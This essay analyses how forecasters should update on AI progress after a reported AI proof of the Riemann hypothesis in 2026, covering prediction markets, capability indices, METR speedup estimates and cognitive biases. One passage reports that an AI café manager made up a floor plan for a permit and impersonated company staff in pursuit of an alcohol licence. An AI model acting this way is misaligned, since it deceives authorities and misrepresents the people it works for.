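Selection also affects which forecasters get credit. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is resolved on November 21, 2026, one day after the actual announcement. In the same story, Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof are resolved the following February, although they had already been proved. With enough people posting dates, one of them will be almost exactly right. Matt Schwartz has a better claim to credit. In December 2024 Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that a proof would come by the end of 2026, and won $200.

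### How surprising the Riemann proof was

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the Metaculus date for a proof was still in the 2040s in July and was 2035 just before the announcement. Some of the entries were probably stale, so he assumes that forecasters really expected a proof somewhat before 2035, though not nearly as early as 2026. The shift since July was reasonable even though the problem was still open, because OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, in September and released its October results a few weeks later.

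Tao's estimate, made thirty-five days before the announcement, was later still. He thought the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested "maybe 2050". He had explained in a March interview, which Understanding AI quotes, that mathematicians prize problems like Riemann partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. His two forecasts were consistent, because he expected AI to solve many conjectures, some of them well known, while this one remained unsolved.

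A median date is a poor guide to how surprising an early arrival is. In June, Metaculus forecasters had a median of December 2035 on the broader question about AI and the Millennium problems, but they gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Spread evenly over the remaining three and a half years, that is about 4% for the second half of 2026. The superforecasters' estimate of 10% for another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 was higher, but it covered every remaining problem and solutions by people as well as AI. A tiny play-money market, Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, was at about 25% in February. Informed people could therefore have put the chance of the proof anywhere from about 4% to much higher.

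Claude gave the lowest estimate, a 0.05% probability of a proof within 40 days, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. When shown the result, it identified its biggest mistake as failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask about a proof in the next 40 days if they have heard that one exists.

Others had expected the proof, at least roughly. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner companion asked him the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away, and that he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Under the hypothesis, certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, lie exactly on a line. AI had already proved that none of them is more than 3/8 from that line, whereas mathematicians had long known only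 that the distance is less than 1/2.

That partial result should have moved forecasts before the full proof did. The news had been more ambiguous in August, when Claude made its first major advance on the distribution of primes. Scientific American stressed that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a proof than a week earlier. That was a fair description of the mathematics, but a forecaster still had reason to raise the odds of an eventual proof a little, because a model that can advance the subject at all is more likely to settle its main question later.

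### Reacting before the news

In December 2024 Yudkowsky told readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that they would predictably get that news one day, so they should feel that way now instead of acting surprised later. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to emotions. Someone who is certain that a proof will come, and knows that it will make them take AI more seriously, already has the information they need to do so.

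The argument works for *whether* AI will prove the theorem but not for *when*. Someone who was certain AI would eventually prove it, and expected the proof around 2035, still learned something in November 2026, because a proof nine years early is more likely if progress is fast. Mowshowitz allowed for this in his version of the advice, written four days after Yudkowsky's. He told readers to feel the shock immediately, undo a little of it whenever the estimated date moved later, and save some for the day the news arrived.

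Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that when it did arrive, he felt only a small lurch and "mostly did not update", although the timing surprised him. Earlier advances in mathematics had already moved his forecast most of the way. A small reaction can be correct even to a spectacular result, as an invented example shows. A forecaster starts in the summer with the same probabilities as before: 30% for a plateau, 50% for steady progress and 20% for acceleration. October's results have a 10% chance under a plateau, 40% under steady progress and 80% under acceleration. Given those results, a Riemann proof by the end of the year has a 20% chance under a plateau, 40% under steady progress and 60% under acceleration.

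| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After the October results | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| After the Riemann proof | 3% | 44% | 53% |

Most of the change came in October. The Riemann proof was only three times as probable under acceleration as under a plateau, because anyone who knew the October results already knew that AI could do remarkable mathematics. A second forecaster who agrees with all these numbers but paid no attention until November 20 would raise their probability of acceleration from 20% to 53% in a day. The new probability is right, and the jump looks like a wild reaction to one theorem only because the forecaster made the mistake of not updating in October.

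Mowshowitz thinks late corrections like this are common. Shortly before the proof, several forecasters had moved their timelines after METR reported on the speed of progress at Anthropic. He asked why they had needed METR's report before they believed what the companies were already disclosing about their own pace. But the report surprised at least one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who had given about a 4% chance to acceleration of the kind METR measured. A result that a forecaster's own model made so unlikely can justify a large change, and this one was a measured rate of progress rather than a yes-or-no event.

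The proof is weaker evidence about AI if the problem was already close to being solved. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof on the same day, after working on it for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a New York Times article in which Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls Masullo's proof credible and without major gaps. Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission. But if a person working alone came close by a completely different route, the problem was probably closer to being solved than its reputation suggested, and a weaker AI could have solved it. In the first example, suppose this raises the chances of a solution from 5%, 30% and 60% to 15%, 40% and 65%. The solution then raises the probability of acceleration to 35% instead of 42%.

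A burst of spending can also bring a milestone forward without models improving any faster. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* summarises a BBC report that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing power for problems like these. Claude also had help from Levent Alpöge, who suggested combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the model to the right version of the problem, although he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. So a forecast should estimate the probability that an expert with a strong model proves the result, which is higher than the probability that an AI proves it alone.

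The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and anticipated a long struggle for humans to understand the proof. The institute has good reason to care about that understanding, but it matters less for a forecast of AI ability, since the computer check already establishes that the system found a valid proof. In an interview summarised by Globes, Martin Bridson, the institute's president, concluded from the past few months that scientific breakthroughs researchers thought were decades away may come much sooner. The evidence for this is direct in mathematics, but in other sciences it depends on how far mathematical ability carries over.

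### The size of two reactions

Dividing a forecaster's odds after some news by their odds before it gives the likelihood ratio they implicitly assigned to the news. The P versus NP market rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, which moved the odds from 1:19 to at least even, a ratio of 19 or more. Shane Legg's move from 50% to 65% for minimal AGI by 2028 took the odds from even to 65:35, a ratio of about 1.9. The market moved at least three times as many percentage points as Legg did, but the evidence implied by its move was at least ten times as strong.

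To justify a ratio of 19 from the Riemann proof alone, traders would have to believe that it was 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP falls before 2028 as in one where it doesn't. The limit from earlier shows how demanding this is. A trader who gave a Riemann proof by the end of 2026 a 10% chance could multiply the 5% by at most ten, reaching 50% only if a quick resolution of P versus NP would have guaranteed the Riemann proof first. After October's partial result, 20% would have been a more sensible estimate for Riemann, and the limit falls to 25%. (The exact date of the proof could add a little to these figures.)

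In the same week as the Riemann news, on November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the answer that most researchers expect to the P versus NP question, and it concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Someone who had reached 25% after Riemann would need only to triple their odds to get to 50%, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs could plausibly justify that.

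A day later, OpenAI proved a lower bound on the work needed to multiply large matrices. The proof probably came too late to explain the price Mowshowitz saw, but it is good evidence for anyone forecasting P versus NP now. A lower bound shows that no method can beat a certain speed, and a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show the same kind of limit. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected this result to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

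Expert opinion had shifted too. In June the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, while in November Aaronson thought a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far" off, according to Forgacs, in *AI, kvantové počítače a budúcnosť krypta*. In October OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger form of the belief that P ≠ NP. Ryan Williams of MIT responded that computer scientists should put a little more weight on P = NP, as Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reports. The disproof is mainly evidence about which answer is true, while the market is about whether anyone settles the question in time. The market price was also still 5% several weeks after the news.

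Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction from a starting price that was too low, and had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. If the old price should have been 15%, the odds had to rise less than sixfold to reach 50%, rather than 19-fold. The new price is therefore easier to defend than the old one, and much of the jump looks like a late correction.

Prices for other dates suggest that traders were not reasoning carefully. They gave a 16% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, with verification, in the 37 days left in 2026. If that rate continued, the chance by the end of 2027 would be about 85%, but the market's price for that date was just over 50%. The two prices are compatible if traders suspected that a company already had a proof and was about to publish it. Without such a rumour, 16% was too high. Mowshowitz also thought it was too high, and he thought the odds for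 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

Legg's update needs much less support. It would be enough to see an event that had a 19% chance of happening if minimal AGI comes by 2028 and a 10% chance if it comes later. His target is also less closely connected to the Riemann hypothesis. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he uses the term to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Most people can't prove theorems, so a proof in pure mathematics should move his forecast less than it moves a forecast about P versus NP.

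The Riemann proof was probably not Legg's main reason for moving to 65%. Inc. Russia reports the rise alongside several November results, including the proof and new work on quantum gravity, but quotes no explanation from him. His 50% had long been stable. He gave it in December 2025 and, according to CNA, was still "comfortable" with it in mid-September 2026, after Navier–Stokes. More than two months of other news followed before he gave the 65%, including the October results and METR's report on Anthropic. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 is a modest response to all of that. It would still be defensible as a response to the Riemann proof alone, but then Legg would have to explain why the rest of the autumn's news had not changed his forecast.

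## What a milestone shows about speed and about other abilities

The Riemann proof shows only that Claude, working with one expert, could solve one problem by November 2026. People tend to conclude from a result like this that AI has gained a new ability, that AI progress has sped up, and that AI will soon do other kinds of work equally well. Each of these conclusions needs further evidence.

| Conclusion | Extra evidence it needs |
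|---|---|
| AI has gained a new ability | Older models fail at the same problem, with the same instructions and as many attempts |
| Progress has sped up | Scores for several models before and after the milestone, all on one scale |
| Other abilities will follow | Results in the other kind of work, or a record of the two kinds improving together |

### Whether the ability is new

About 80 years ago the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. He thought he knew essentially the best arrangement, and most mathematicians agreed. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this *unit distance conjecture* by finding a better one. The model was a general language model and used no mathematical software. According to Wiblin, it listed the possible ways of disproving the conjecture,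 ruled out all but one, and worked on that one until it succeeded.

The announcement implied that the new model could do something earlier models couldn't. The Intrinsic Perspective newsletter's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that nobody could know this without a *control*, a comparison in which older models try the same problem. The mathematician Xiao Ma provided part of one by getting GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce the disproof. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked it for a few profound ideas and had it expand on one of them.

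Those short hints told the model that a disproof exists, which removed two obstacles that mathematicians had faced. Few had tried to disprove the conjecture, because they believed it. Wiblin reports that one had started down the route the model took, but gave up when the work grew complicated and success was uncertain. Ma's experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 Pro could carry out the argument, but weaker evidence that it would have found the argument unaided. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. The Intrinsic Perspective considered that a small gain, since a developer could easily automate the same prompts.

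The number of attempts matters too, and OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had spent on open problems before it got this result. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An older model with a 0.1% chance per attempt and 2,000 attempts would succeed just over 86% of the time, and so would a newer model with a 1% chance and 200 attempts. The newer model is a real improvement, since it is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, but someone who sees only the published solution can't tell which case produced it. If a company gives the new model 2,000 attempts and never tries the old one, the effect of the extra attempts will look like greater ability.

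A fair control would give several older models the same problem, instructions and number of attempts before the solution is public, and would report the failures. A clean test is no longer possible after publication, because later models may have been trained on the solution and the testers know which hints help.

The missing control probably matters little for a forecast in this case. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on April 23, so Ma's result makes the ability's arrival only about four weeks earlier. The correction would be larger if GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, could also have done it, and The Intrinsic Perspective says nobody knows which version could do it first. A milestone's date is the latest date the ability could have arrived, so anyone who treats it as the arrival date will think progress is more sudden than it is.

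The Intrinsic Perspective also asked why many more problems weren't being solved if the ability was already so widely available. Many more were solved over the next six months, but by then the companies had better models and were also spending heavily on such problems. The successes therefore don't show how much each factor contributed.

### The Mythos jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a good test of whether one model can show that progress has sped up. In the system card, the report of test results released with the model, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" in scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude models had improved steadily for two years on Anthropic's private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Wiblin reads the graph as showing that Mythos brought six months' progress in three months. Todd estimated about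 six months' progress in 2.2 months, and the title of a LessWrong post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, gives a higher figure. These estimates imply that progress was two to more than four times as fast as before.

Anthropic's own estimate varied about as much. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, explains that Anthropic splits the graph at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. According to hugobowne's *Overview* of the system card, the ratio for Mythos was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the split point. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers rather than help from AI. Most of the tests in the index were too easy for Mythos, which made its score less certain.

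A single model isn't enough to tell whether a company has made a one-off gain or a lasting change in its rate of progress. The table shows progress in months at the old rate, first for a company whose new model puts it three months ahead of its trend, and then for a company whose rate permanently doubles.

| Months since the last model before the jump | One-off gain of three months | Lasting doubling of the rate |
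|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 12 | 15 | 24 |

The two are identical on the day the new model comes out and then separate.

The next release suggested that the gain was a one-off. Two months after the preview, Anthropic announced its successor, Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Wiblin found that progress over those two months had returned to its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos heavily in their own research. He attributes the jump to the model's size. Mythos is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the previous Opus models. Larger models perform better, so training one earlier than past practice would have predicted could put Anthropic ahead of its trend once, without changing the pace afterwards. If he is right, a similar jump should happen every year or two, whenever a company can afford a new largest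 model.

Two points two months apart are weak evidence for this. The best score on the public index rises about 14 points a year, so in two months it would rise about 2.4 points at the normal rate and 4.7 at double that rate. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 alone is more than six points wide. Anthropic's index includes many more tests and may be more precise, but two months is still a short baseline. Wiblin made the same point in July, and added that nobody should be especially shocked if Anthropic's next release showed progress speeding up again.

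Later models did show a sustained speedup. Anthropic finished training three further unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. As the data came in, the estimated speedup rose from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 in METR's report, which included the unreleased models. A single three-month gain on top of normal progress would have given Anthropic 15 months' progress in the year to October 2026. METR's central estimate is about 23 months, and the low end of its interval is 18. Even a six-month gain, near the top of the estimates for Mythos, would only reach 18. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on size alone.

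The one-off reading was reasonable in July but looks wrong now, at least for Anthropic as a whole. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR has doubts about the comparison because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speedup measured against it, and because the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

A genuine jump can differ in size between fields. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined hacking tests into its own index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Here too, the initial evidence lacked a control. The Intrinsic Perspective notes that existing models could also find the security flaw Anthropic used as its flagship example of Mythos's abilities, given a thorough enough search.

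### The change of rate in 2024

Data from a much longer period suggest that the whole field sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used index scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record when they came out, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend on April 8, 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

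Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers used two standard scores that penalise the extra parameters. By the stricter score, the data are 5.7 times as probable with a bend as without one, so someone who began at even odds should be about 85% confident in the bend. The researchers also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times and refitted both versions. The version with a bend scored better in about 80% of the samples by the stricter score and in 90% by the other. The 90% confidence interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1.

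This analysis didn't test a curve that steepens smoothly. Epoch AI tested such curves in April 2026, in the report that favoured separate lines for reasoning models and all others on three of four measures. Epoch AI fitted eight shapes to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Several smoothly steepening curves also did well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence about the exact rate or shape.

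Two of three estimates place the bend before the arrival of reasoning models, which are the obvious explanation for it. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the bend ends on August 19. For METR's time horizons, a commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* got a median estimate of late April 2024, with 95% of the estimates before mid-May. If that is right, some models without reasoning were already on the faster trend. However, Epoch AI dates the bend in METR's data to October, after o1-preview.

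The fitting method could account for much of the mismatch. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines that didn't have to meet, and the line for reasoning models began almost five points above the other in September 2024. The two lines cross if extended back to February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. If the real change was a jump followed by a steeper climb, a fit that forces the lines to meet will tend to put the bend too early, so an early bend is weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

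A more basic objection is that capability itself may not have changed pace. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares Epoch AI's index to IQ. The size of each point depends on assumptions in the statistical model, and people design benchmarks with current AI models in mind. The bends in the index and in METR's horizons might then share one distortion, so they may not be independent evidence. But the distortion would have had to change around 2024 to produce a bend, and the post's general argument gives no reason why it would.

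The speedup may also be narrower than a general index suggests. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. WeirdML, the one measure that didn't accelerate, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused recent training on work under such limits, but it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

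In Epoch AI's latest update, with data up to September 1, 2026, the highest score to date among reasoning models rises in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models without reasoning. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the line was at 162.0. None of the models in the data that came out between then and mid-August scored higher. The public data therefore show one lasting change in the rate, in 2024, and no second one by the summer of 2026.

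That is compatible with what METR found at Anthropic. The decisive evidence there came from unreleased models. Anthropic had also been catching up, and one company can double its pace for a while without the frontier moving twice as fast. Anthropic's best public score rose from 150.0 in November 2025 to 162.5 the following June, a rate of 23 points a year, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro was already three points ahead at the start of that period.

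### Jumps in the history of technology

Forecasters should believe in a jump more readily if technologies have often jumped before. In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published a survey of historical jumps, measuring each by how many years of progress at the previous rate had arrived at once. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons and the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the world's longest bridge span in 1931. The group found 53 other jumps that were smaller or less clear-cut.

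Large jumps happen but are rare, and the survey probably overstates how common they are because the researchers looked for likely cases. By this standard, the Mythos jump was tiny, equal to only months of progress. But the standard suits slow-moving technologies better than AI. A century of progress at 14 points a year would be 1,400 points, and the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by fewer than 40 since GPT-4. The more useful lesson for AI is that a jump doesn't necessarily change the rate of progress afterwards. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge took the record six years after the George Washington Bridge opened, with a span only 20% longer.

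### From checkable work to messy work

In mathematics and programming, unlike in most jobs, a computer can often check the answer. Developers can let a model make many attempts, have software mark each one, and reinforce whatever led to success. Running a business is messier because the goals conflict, the results of a decision may take months to appear, and even then it may be unclear whether the decision was right. Wiblin, who collected these results in July 2026, thinks one of the largest open questions in forecasting AI is how far training on checkable work improves a model's performance on messy work.

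| Test | Kind of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders prefer the human expert's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| AA-Briefcase | A month's work in areas such as product management | Fable 5 fully completes about 3% of tasks |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500 | Models finish with about $10,000; a good human player could make over $60,000 |
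| Café in Stockholm | A real café with an AI manager | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | A real shop with an AI manager | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

The company Andon Labs set up the café and the shop. In the café, an AI called Mona arranged electricity and broadband, and it manages two baristas through a messaging app. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated Andon Labs employees in attempts to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs, though the café can't cook them. By July the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. The AI in charge of the shop handles daily operations passably but does almost no long-term planning.

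One reading is that AI is simply behind at messy work. A year earlier, models finished the vending-machine simulation with about $1,000, a tenth of what they make now. Wiblin describes the overall change as one from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Most new cafés fail under human managers too, and the shop spent much of its money on San Francisco rent. Without a human manager running a similar business in the same place, we can learn little from the losses about how far the AI is from human level.

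The other reading is that the models lack an ability that training on checkable work doesn't supply. Their mistakes tend to involve deciding what matters. In the vending-machine simulation, they don't work out how to maximise their profit, as a sensible human player would. GDPval supports this reading indirectly. In September 2025 the best models beat the experts on about 40% of its tasks, and now they almost always win, but each of those tasks is clearly defined in advance. (AI also marks the recent answers, which could inflate the models' scores.) On AA-Briefcase, where models have to sort through thousands of messy files, Fable 5 rarely completes everything. Fable 5 also set the record on Epoch AI's index in June, so a high score on that index doesn't guarantee that a model can handle a month of messy work.

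The results of Anthropic's tests of research judgement depend heavily on the cases chosen. When its researchers picked cases where they had taken a wrong direction, Mythos proposed a better one 64% of the time, but in cases where they thought they had chosen well, AI did so only 20% of the time. In both sets of cases, AI models that knew how the work had turned out judged which direction was better.

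None of this shows whether the gap is closing. Wiblin points out that the two kinds of work have no common scale, so nobody can say whether models improve faster at one than at the other. Epoch AI found that benchmark scores in different fields rise and fall together, but this doesn't help much because benchmarks mostly consist of work that is easy to mark.

The Riemann proof also leaves the question open. Understanding AI describes two possibilities. The proof may resemble the mathematical work that goes into improving AI models, and so could foreshadow faster progress. Or models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. By Bayes' rule, the proof is evidence for one of these possibilities only if it was more likely to happen in that case. A forecaster who expected AI to master mathematics either way learns almost nothing from the proof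 about whether AI can plan a wedding, and would learn more from seeing AI run a shop at a profit.

How a model finds a proof could still be informative. Wiblin said he would revise his view if models began to have flashes of insight that recast a whole problem, because training doesn't directly reward those, and the same ability might carry over to economics, chemistry or AI research. He saw no such insight in the unit distance result, which combined existing ideas methodically. The Riemann proof is harder to interpret, because Alpöge suggested combining the two ideas that Claude then developed.

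## Why forecasters overreact and underreact to recent results

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of an update, but few people do the calculation when news arrives. They rely on quicker judgments, and psychologists have measured the resulting errors since the 1960s. Some of these errors lead people to change their minds too much and others too little, so we can't tell from a list of biases whether AI forecasters overreact or underreact. It is also easy to pick whichever bias discredits a forecast one already dislikes.

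### Anchoring on a level or on a jump

*Anchoring* means starting an estimate from a salient number and adjusting too little from it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question.

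In another of their experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time to multiply only the first few numbers, and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

A new AI result is real evidence, but forecasters can overreact by anchoring on the size of the latest jump or underreact by anchoring on the level AI has reached. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of a model released two months earlier. Someone who anchors on the jump will expect horizons to keep doubling every two months, reaching 768 hours in a year. Someone who anchors on the level will expect next year's models to be somewhat better than this year's, at perhaps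 20 hours. METR's trend for models since 2023, about sevenfold growth a year, gives 85 hours. The first forecast is about nine times that figure, and the second is less than a quarter of it.

The trend can also be the wrong guide if the rate has changed. When METR introduced its measure in 2025, it noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, instead of every seven. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that suggestion was fairly speculative and rested on six data points, but METR's larger task set later confirmed the faster pace. People who treated the jump as the new rate were right, though they had little evidence for it at the time.

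### Vivid cases and typical ones

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1973 by playing people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. Of the 99 people who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Famous proofs by AI are likewise easier to remember than the problems AI tried and failed to solve, most of which never reach the news.

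People also judge probability by resemblance. In a study the pair published the same year, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. Some had heard that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others had heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the first group's odds should have been more than five times the second's, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers. One sketch described a man only as able, motivated and well liked, which doesn't help tell an engineer from a lawyer, and both groups put his chance at 50%. With no sketch at all, people correctly answered 70% or 30%, so they knew how to use the proportions but ignored them when given even an uninformative description.

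Forecasters make the corresponding mistake in AI when they judge how close human-level AI is by how human the latest system seems. A chatbot can seem nearly human when it talks fluently and far from human when it makes a mistake no child would make. The same model can give both impressions on the same day, and neither can replace a record of how fast models have been improving.

### Recent change and exponential growth

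Forecasters tend to give the latest change too much weight. In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues had participants predict the next values of computer-generated series. The predictions followed the most recent value too closely, especially in series where it was a poor guide to what came next. Investors seem to do something similar. Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler (1985) compared the 35 American shares that had performed worst over three years with the 35 that had performed best. Over the next three years, the losers beat the market by 19.6% on average, and the winners trailed it by 5%. De Bondt and Thaler concluded that investors had pushed prices too far in both directions, although other economists attribute part of the difference to risk.

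Extrapolating from a short stretch of data can produce absurd forecasts. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, reports Wiblin's calculation that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did in early 2026, it would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028.

The best-known error in forecasting growth is underestimating it. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is around 22,000. In experiments like this, two-thirds of participants commonly gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

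These findings are compatible, because people can extrapolate too much on one scale and too little on another. Suppose a time horizon goes from four hours to eight. Someone who expects it to grow by four hours each period will predict 28 hours after five more periods, while continued doubling gives 256. Specialists in AI forecasting plot horizons on a logarithmic scale, so they mostly avoid this mistake. They risk instead the overreaction De Bondt and Thaler described, by drawing a steep line through the last few points.

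### Slow revision of old beliefs

Ward Edwards (1968) thought that people's main failing was to learn too little from evidence, which he called *conservatism*. In the experiments he reviewed, participants knew that one bag of poker chips was 70% red and another was 70% blue. The experimenter chose a bag at random and drew 12 chips, eight red and four blue, returning each one before the next draw. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the final odds are (7/3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Most people put the probability between 70% and 80%. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their estimates as much as they should have after one.

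Dale Griffin and Tversky (1992) argued that the same people overreact in one experiment and underreact in another because they respond mainly to how striking the evidence is and too little to how much of it there is. In one of their tests, participants knew that a coin landed on one side 60% of the time and had to say how likely that side was to be heads. Three heads in three spins and 18 heads in 33 spins both imply a 77% chance (odds of 1.5<sup>3</sup> to 1), because both have three more heads than tails. Participants were far more confident after three heads in three spins.

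If Griffin and Tversky are right, forecasters will react too much to a single spectacular result and too little to a long run of unremarkable ones that point the same way. AI produces plenty of both. The Riemann proof is like three heads in three spins, while the slow climb of scores on dozens of benchmarks is more like 18 heads in 33.

### What accurate forecasters did

Most of these experiments used artificial tasks. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) instead studied over 400,000 real forecasts on almost 500 questions about world politics. The forecasts came from a tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as a president losing office by a certain date, and could revise them at any time until the question closed.

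The researchers scored each forecast as 2(1 − f)<sup>2</sup>, where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and certainty in the wrong answer scores 2. They averaged the scores over every day from a person's first forecast, so early errors still counted after a correction. They also recorded how often people changed their forecasts, by how much, and how often they entered the same number again. Someone who answers 25%, 25%, 45% and then 9% has confirmed a forecast once and changed it twice, by an average of 28 percentage points.

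The most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first answer or make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters had looked up more information and became more accurate as a question went on.

Small updates are not always correct. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made small changes owed their advantage to their first forecasts, and someone who starts close to the truth has less to correct. The size of updates also depends on how often people make them. Someone who checks the news daily might raise a forecast by three points ten times, while someone who checks monthly raises it by 30 points once. Both respond to the same evidence by the same total amount, but the first person's average update is a tenth the size. There is some evidence that restraint itself helps. The organisers randomly assigned some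 forecasters to training in probability, and smaller updates accounted for part of the resulting gain in accuracy. But political news mostly arrives a little at a time, whereas on November 20, 2026, anyone with a 10% forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of the year needed to move almost to 100% at once.

### A test for too much movement

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that favours neither small nor large updates. It compares how far a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. *Uncertainty* at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty on average.

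To prove this, let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of q is p, so the average squared change is the average of q<sup>2</sup>, minus p<sup>2</sup>. Uncertainty goes from p − p<sup>2</sup> to q − q<sup>2</sup>. Since the average of q is p, the average fall in uncertainty is also the average of q<sup>2</sup>, minus p<sup>2</sup>. The average squared change therefore equals the average fall in uncertainty at every step, so their totals are equal too.

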